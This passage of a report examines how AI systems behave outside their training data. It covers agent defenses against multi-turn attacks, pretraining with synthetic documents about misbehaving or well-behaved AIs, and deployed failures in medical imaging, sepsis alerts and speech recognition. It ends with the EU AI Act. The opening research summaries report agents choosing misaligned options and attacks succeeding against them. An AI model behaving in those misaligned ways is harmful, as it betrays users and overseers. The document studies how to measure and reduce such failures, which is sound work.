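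*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) gives a more encouraging result. It used 55 tasks involving files to train or configure several defenses, then tested them in eight other environments, including a database, a code-hosting service and an online shop. Attacks succeeded 41.0% to 63.4% of the time against agents with no added defense, and 15.9% to 33.6% of the time against agents using MAGE, an existing defense. The paper's own method did better than MAGE in nearly every case. Much of the protection therefore carried over to tools that the defenses hadn't been prepared for.

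These results are compatible because safe behavior can carry over substantially and still carry over less well than the ability to do the task. The tests also changed the tools but kept a similar kind of danger, in which the risk is spread over several turns. An agent might recognize that danger in a new environment and still miss a different kind.

Safe behavior also has to last through later training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) used 144 multi-step tasks with simulated tools, in which ordinary requests carried some risk. Agents kept 84% of their safety gain after they were trained to be more helpful. The researchers had expected them to lose most of it, as chatbots had in earlier work. This shows that safety training can last, but not that it covers tasks of other kinds or lengths.

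### Broader examples of safe behavior

Developers can also add examples of safe behavior as early as pretraining. Besides their synthetic documents about misbehaving AIs, Tice and colleagues tested synthetic documents about AIs that behave well in similar situations, and a filter that removed most discussion of AI. Both sets of documents covered the situations in one group of test questions, but not those in a second group based on textbooks. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any later training.

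| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing discussion of AI. The benefit extended to questions without matching documents, but the harm from bad examples did not. After later training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples still chose the misaligned option 9% of the time on the first group, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by at most four points.

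These figures need some caution. Guessing would give 50% on these two-option questions, so the unfiltered model's 45% may reflect little preference either way. The same language model also wrote both groups of questions in the same format. A model that picks the acceptable option from a list might still behave differently when it has to decide what to do during a long task.

Safety text near the end of pretraining can also make refusals last longer. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models that finished pretraining on 500 million tokens of either safety text or ordinary web text, then received the same further training. On one set of unsafe requests, the measure of how far refusals had eroded was 51.2 with web text and 35.7 with safety text. A single pass through the 219 million distinct tokens of safety text gave 35.3, so repeating the text didn't explain the difference.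 In another test, 196 of the 1,000 requests overlapped with the safety data. The researchers removed them before reporting the results, because keeping them would have counted requests the model had already seen as evidence of carryover to new ones.

### What laboratory tests can show about unforeseen use

Researchers can isolate the cause of a failure by changing one condition at a time. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the same model the same instructions with and without access to tools, so any difference in behavior must come from the tools. It uses a single task, transferring money, to keep the comparison clean, so its results may not apply to an agent that edits medical records.

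A laboratory can also estimate an upper limit on the failure rate for the kinds of request it samples. If a system handles 3,000 randomly chosen requests without failing, its failure rate on such requests is probably below 0.1%, but at a million requests a day that could still mean up to 1,000 failures daily. As with benchmarks, the limit doesn't apply to kinds of request missing from the sample.

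To learn about unforeseen requests, researchers can leave a whole language, subject or set of tools out of safety training and then test the system on it. The omitted category isn't truly unforeseen, because the researchers already know about it, but repeating the test with many categories shows how much results vary. In the tests of Qwen-3-8B, the share of unsafe replies after the same fine-tuning ranged from 2.5% in Thai to 96.2% in Swahili, so a developer would have little basis for assuming that an untested language would be close to the average.

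## Deployed systems: failures outside the training sample and limits on use

The best-known reports of AI systems failing outside their training sample date from 2018 to 2021 and come from medicine and speech recognition. Later measurements have given different results in some of these cases.

### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two US hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai in New York, and kept images from a third, in Indiana, for testing. They simulated a screening task rather than studying a product in use. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives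 1.

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both combined | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Networks trained only on images from NIH or only on images from Mount Sinai did significantly worse on images from the other. They showed no significant drop on images from Indiana, but these included only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to rule out a moderate drop.

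The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on the combined test but only 0.815 in Indiana. Most of this gap comes from an inflated score on the combined test. Within each hospital system, the network did about as well as one trained there alone. But 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's, so knowing where an image came from is enough to make a good guess at the diagnosis. A rule that ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. A network trained to recognize the source was right for over 99.9% of images from both places, partly because of the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient.

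Zech and colleagues then isolated the effect of pooling such different sources. They built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two systems.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC on combined test | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
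| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

This experiment is unusually good evidence that the composition of a training set can make a model look better than it is. The evidence that accuracy fell in Indiana is weaker, because the confidence intervals for those scores overlap. In the first table, the network trained on both sources scored highest in Indiana, so pooling them may even have helped there.

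Outside that experiment, the hospitals differed in more than their patients. Each labeled its images by a different method, and Mount Sinai's method counted an image as positive whenever a radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable scanners used for patients too ill to go to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers and had different rates of pneumonia, and a network distinguished their images without error. Two newer X-ray models described earlier also lost much of their accuracy on a second collection in 2025.

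### Eye screening in Thailand and India

Google developed a system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses who used it in 11 Thai clinics. The system had been over 90% accurate in the laboratory and could give a result within ten minutes, while a specialist elsewhere could take up to ten weeks. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, it rejected more than a fifth of the clinics' images as too poor to assess. Patients whose images it rejected had to see a specialist on another day. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse reported screening only 10 patients in two hours.

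According to the article, the rejections occurred because Google had trained the system on high-quality scans and set it to reject anything below a certain quality, while nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The training data are therefore part of the explanation, but a lower threshold would also have reduced the rejections, at the risk of more wrong results. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, agrees that such systems need training for variable lighting. The remedy during the study was to change the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patients' records before deciding whether to refer anyone.

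Later studies found high accuracy in use. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients in Thailand's national program, where specialists also checked every image. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined a random sample of 4,537 patients from about 600,000 the system had screened. The system detected 97.0% of severe cases and correctly ruled out severe disease in 96.4% of patients without it. It rated the four severe cases it missed as moderate, so those patients still got a referral. Google employees took part in the study.

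Those percentages cover only images of acceptable quality. The system rejected 20.9% of the Indian images, about the same share as in the Thai clinics, whereas human graders rejected 13.1%. Its developers had included images from Indian hospitals in the training data, so local data did not eliminate the problem. The photographer may matter more. MDedge, a medical news outlet, describes a comparison in which 42.5% of retinal photographs taken by medical assistants in primary care were unusable, against 14.5% of those taken by a trained photographer in specialist clinics.

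### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, sells a model that updates each patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. With alerts triggered by scores of 6 or higher, the model flagged 18% of hospitalizations and missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About 12% of its alerts were correct.

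In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blames the tool's inaccuracy on the labels Epic used to train it. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognize as sepsis, and when. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and ignored scores that came after an intervention. The two groups could therefore label the same patient differently, and more records with Epic's labels wouldn't have resolved that difference.

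Results for the same model also vary greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, and *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* calculates a pooled AUC of 0.65. A study at one hospital, such as the one in Michigan, can't show how well the model works in general.

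Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). At each site, they chose a threshold that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases they analyzed.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
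| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version is clearly better than the original, whose AUC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. However, a score of 20 would have triggered an alert only in Michigan. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is easier to predict when it begins before the patient reaches the hospital, and the two sites with the highest AUCs had more such cases.

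Epic had changed the type of model and addressed earlier problems with its method, and each site had tuned the new version on its own records. Wong and colleagues can't tell how well it would do without local tuning. They also warn that the alerts may have affected the test, because a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both a culture and antibiotics, and an alert could prompt those orders. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier level, so a large effect is less likely. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations still used the original version.

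### Speech recognition

Word error rate is the number of words that a speech recognition system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. In 2020, Koenecke and co-authors tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The average rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, according to Digital Watch's *Speech recognition systems present racial disparities, study finds*. The gap was just as large when both groups spoke identical phrases, which suggests that it came from how the systems process sound rather than from vocabulary or grammar. They recommended more inclusive training data, but they had no access to the companies' data and could only infer that it included too few Black speakers.

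*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) repeated the comparison with speakers from the Pacific Northwest, including Mexican American speakers and members of the Yakama, a Native American people.

| Speakers | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7% | 14% | 16% | 21% |
| African American | 9% | 24% | 26% | 21% |
| Yakama | 12% | 24% | 23% | 23% |
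| Mexican American | 13% | 24% | 21% | 35% |

IBM's error rate was the same for African American and white speakers, although the paper describes the gaps as consistent across systems. Amazon's system made fewer errors with African American speakers than any other system made with white speakers. These recordings differ from the 2020 recordings, so the lower rates don't prove that the industry has improved.

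Recording conditions can affect error rates more than the supplier or the speaker's group does. In *Decoding disparities*, Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024) tested speech recognition on conversations between patients and nurses in home care. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* reports that the median error rate with an Amazon system was 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients. Both rates are several times higher than Amazon's in the Pacific Northwest recordings, although the two studies may have used different versions of its software.

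Recent papers disagree about how much the training data is to blame. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) cites earlier work and attributes the gaps mainly to data dominated by white speakers of Standard American English. It also mentions that systems fail to recognize the habitual "be" of African American English, as in "she be working". *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025) argues that harm can arise at every stage, from data collection and annotation to evaluation and deployment. For example, a transcriber who doesn't know the dialect may write down the wrong words, and adding more recordings transcribed this way would repeat the error.

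### Why field cases rarely isolate curation

When a system goes into use, the users, equipment, procedures and definition of the right answer may change at once. To measure the effect of curation in the field, researchers would have to train the same model on two selections of data and run both versions at the same sites, with the same labels, equipment, thresholds and procedures. None of the studies of products in use did this. Wong and colleagues came closest, because both versions of Epic's model scored the same patients, but those versions differed in much more than their training data.

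A change in how common a condition is can look like a model failure. Suppose a model catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. In a hospital where 7% of patients have sepsis, 31% of its alerts are correct. In a hospital where 2% have it, only 11% are correct, although the model detects sepsis equally well in both.

People also use a system differently than its testers do. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the laboratory but did worse than a Google search when volunteers used them. The article attributes this to how the volunteers wrote their prompts. Training on more hesitant and incomplete descriptions might help, and so might having the chatbot ask more questions, but the comparison doesn't show which would help more.

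### Declaring where a system may operate

A developer who can't cover every condition can limit the system to those they have prepared for. Makers of automated vehicles call these conditions the operational design domain, which includes things like the roads, speeds, weather and times of day in which the vehicle may drive itself. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses the same idea in its guidance on machine learning and asks applicants to show that their data are complete and representative for the declared domain. For a system that recognizes runways, the developer might list altitudes, angles of approach and lighting, then collect examples from every part of that domain.

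Medical regulators limit systems by their intended use. LumineticsCore was the first automated system for diabetic retinopathy that the US Food and Drug Administration authorized. In a trial with 900 primary care patients, it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the other patients, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. The original 2018 authorization limited its use to one camera model and to adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The camera restriction removes one way a clinic's equipment could differ from the equipment used in testing.

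A limit on use can also exclude many of the people who need the system. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the new sepsis model's scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because early scores proved unreliable. Wong and colleagues therefore left out the patients who developed sepsis in that period. In Michigan, these patients were 30.1% of all sepsis cases, and the model's AUC of 0.82 there applies only to the remaining patients.

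A declared domain can also contain situations that the developer handled badly. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation after a Waymo driverless taxi in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 similar violations, some of them after Waymo had updated its software. In December, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles. School buses are common on the streets where Waymo chose to operate, so limiting use by location and weather didn't prevent the failure. The recall concerned the software's behavior and doesn't establish whether the training data contained too few stopped buses.

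### Watching for unfamiliar inputs

Developers can also have a system check each input and pass unfamiliar ones to a person. The simplest check uses the model's confidence and flags any input for which its highest predicted probability falls below a cutoff. Another turns the input into an embedding and measures its distance from the training examples. A third estimates how probable the input is under the training distribution. All three can fail. For the third, Nalisnick and co-authors showed in 2018 that models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which were not in their training data, than to photographs like those they were trained on.

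Checks for rare problems also produce many false alarms. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is of an unfamiliar kind, and a check catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of the rest. It then flags about 51 inputs in every 1,000. About one of them is unfamiliar, and someone has to deal with the other 50.

The burden of rejected inputs may fall mostly on one group. Google's image-quality check works much like a general test for unfamiliar inputs, though it isn't one. In India, it rejected the photographs of 32.5% of patients over 60 and 14.9% of younger patients. Brant and colleagues think that cloudy eyes and pupils that don't widen fully may explain this. Sending these patients to a specialist is safer than guessing, but it takes up specialists' time, which the system was supposed to save.

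A model can still be right about an unfamiliar input. Neural networks could tell which hospital an X-ray came from almost perfectly, so a sensitive check for unfamiliar inputs might flag every image from a new hospital even if the diagnoses were just as accurate there. Such a check also misses cases where the right answer changes but the inputs don't, as with a new clinical definition of sepsis.

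Developers therefore also need to check results. Google's team had experts grade a random sample of about 400 images each quarter. At the rates found in India, such a sample would contain about 13 severe cases that the experts could grade, enough to reveal a collapse in accuracy but not a modest decline. The samples collected over four and a half years were together large enough to be a useful test.

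### What usage logs show

Once people use a system, its logs give the developer a sample of real inputs. The developer can then reweight the training data or tune the mixture on real feedback. Chatbot providers have published studies of such logs. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI and several universities, used automated classifiers to sort about 1.1 million conversations. Practical guidance, information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of use, and programming for only 4.2% of messages. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later, so a mixture matched to the earlier logs would soon have been out of date.

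Anthropic's users looked very different. Handa and co-authors matched about a million conversations with Claude to a US government list of job tasks in early 2025, and 37% of the conversations matched tasks from computing and mathematical occupations. The two studies classify use differently, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Each company's logs cover only the people who chose its product, so a developer who used the other company's figures could badly misjudge how much code its own users need.

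Even the logs of a single product are a selected sample. The ChatGPT study covered consumer accounts, not businesses or firms that build their own products on OpenAI's models. It also left out users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training. Excluding them protects their privacy, but people may opt out because their conversations are sensitive, in which case the logs underrepresent sensitive subjects.

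Failures distort the logs, because people stop bringing tasks that the system fails at. Suppose that 80 of a chatbot's users want help with task A and 20 with task B, each once a month. The chatbot fails at A 5% of the time and at B 60% of the time, and half of the users whose task fails never try again. No new users arrive.

| | First month | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for A | 80 | 69 |
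| Requests for B | 20 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests that are for B | 20% | 3.3% |
| Share of all requests that fail | 16% | 6.8% |

The failure rate has fallen by more than half, although the chatbot hasn't improved. If the developer now matches the training data to the logs, B's share of the training data will fall too, the next model may do worse at B, and still more of the people who use it for B may leave. Heckman faced a similar problem in studying women's wages, because he couldn't observe what women without jobs would have earned.

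*Speech Recognition Tech Is Yet Another Example of Bias*, in Scientific American, describes how Siri, Apple's voice assistant, recognized the writer's name only when she gave it an American pronunciation, and how she eventually stopped using it. The logs therefore lacked her usual speech even while she used Siri, and lacked her voice entirely once she stopped. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that African American users also change how they speak to be understood. A developer who trained on recordings from such devices would get examples of how people speak to the device instead of how they normally talk.

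A developer needs other methods to find out what the logs leave out, such as surveying people who left or never signed up, recording which tasks users abandon, or paying people from missing groups to try the system. After improving the system at a neglected task, the developer can also tell a random group of users about the improvement and see whether they start using the system for that task again. These methods reach only the groups and tasks that someone thinks to ask about, but they don't require the system to already work well for those groups and tasks.

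### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these practices legal duties. Article 10 applies to high-risk systems built by training models on data. High-risk systems include systems for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and certain AI systems in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Providers must document where their data came from and how they prepared them, and state what they assume the data measure and represent. They must also look for biases and gaps that could do harm, and decide how to address them.

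For the system's intended purpose, the data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. They must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioral or functional setting of use, as far as that purpose requires. A provider of eye screening for rural clinics, for example, would have to consider those clinics' cameras, lighting and patients. A large collection of good scans from university hospitals might not be enough. The duty to state what the data measure would also have applied to the main weakness of Epic's first sepsis model, its use of billing codes as labels.

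These rules don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for regulated products.

The Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions stated in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. This definition works for a sepsis alert, because the provider can say which patients the alert will score and test whether the data represent them. It works poorly for a general-purpose model, which the Act defines largely by its ability to perform a wide range of tasks. If the purpose is "to help people with text", almost any collection of text is relevant, but none is clearly representative. If the provider names a few narrow purposes, the data can fit those and still leave out much of what people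 do with the model.

The Act deals with this by regulating general-purpose models separately. Providers of these models must publish a summary of the training content and give technical information to firms that build on them, but Article 10 doesn't require the pretraining data to suit any particular setting. A firm that turns such a model into a high-risk system, for example to rank job applicants, normally becomes its provider and takes on the Article 10 duties. The firm knows the system's purpose but usually can't inspect the pretraining data, and the curators made their decisions before that purpose existed.

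The firm can still control the examples it uses for fine-tuning and testing. For systems whose development doesn't involve training a model, Article 10 applies only to the test data. It isn't obvious whether this provision covers a firm that only writes instructions for someone else's model. If it does, the law would require the firm to test the system on data that represent its applicants, but nobody would have to show that the model's training data included people like them.
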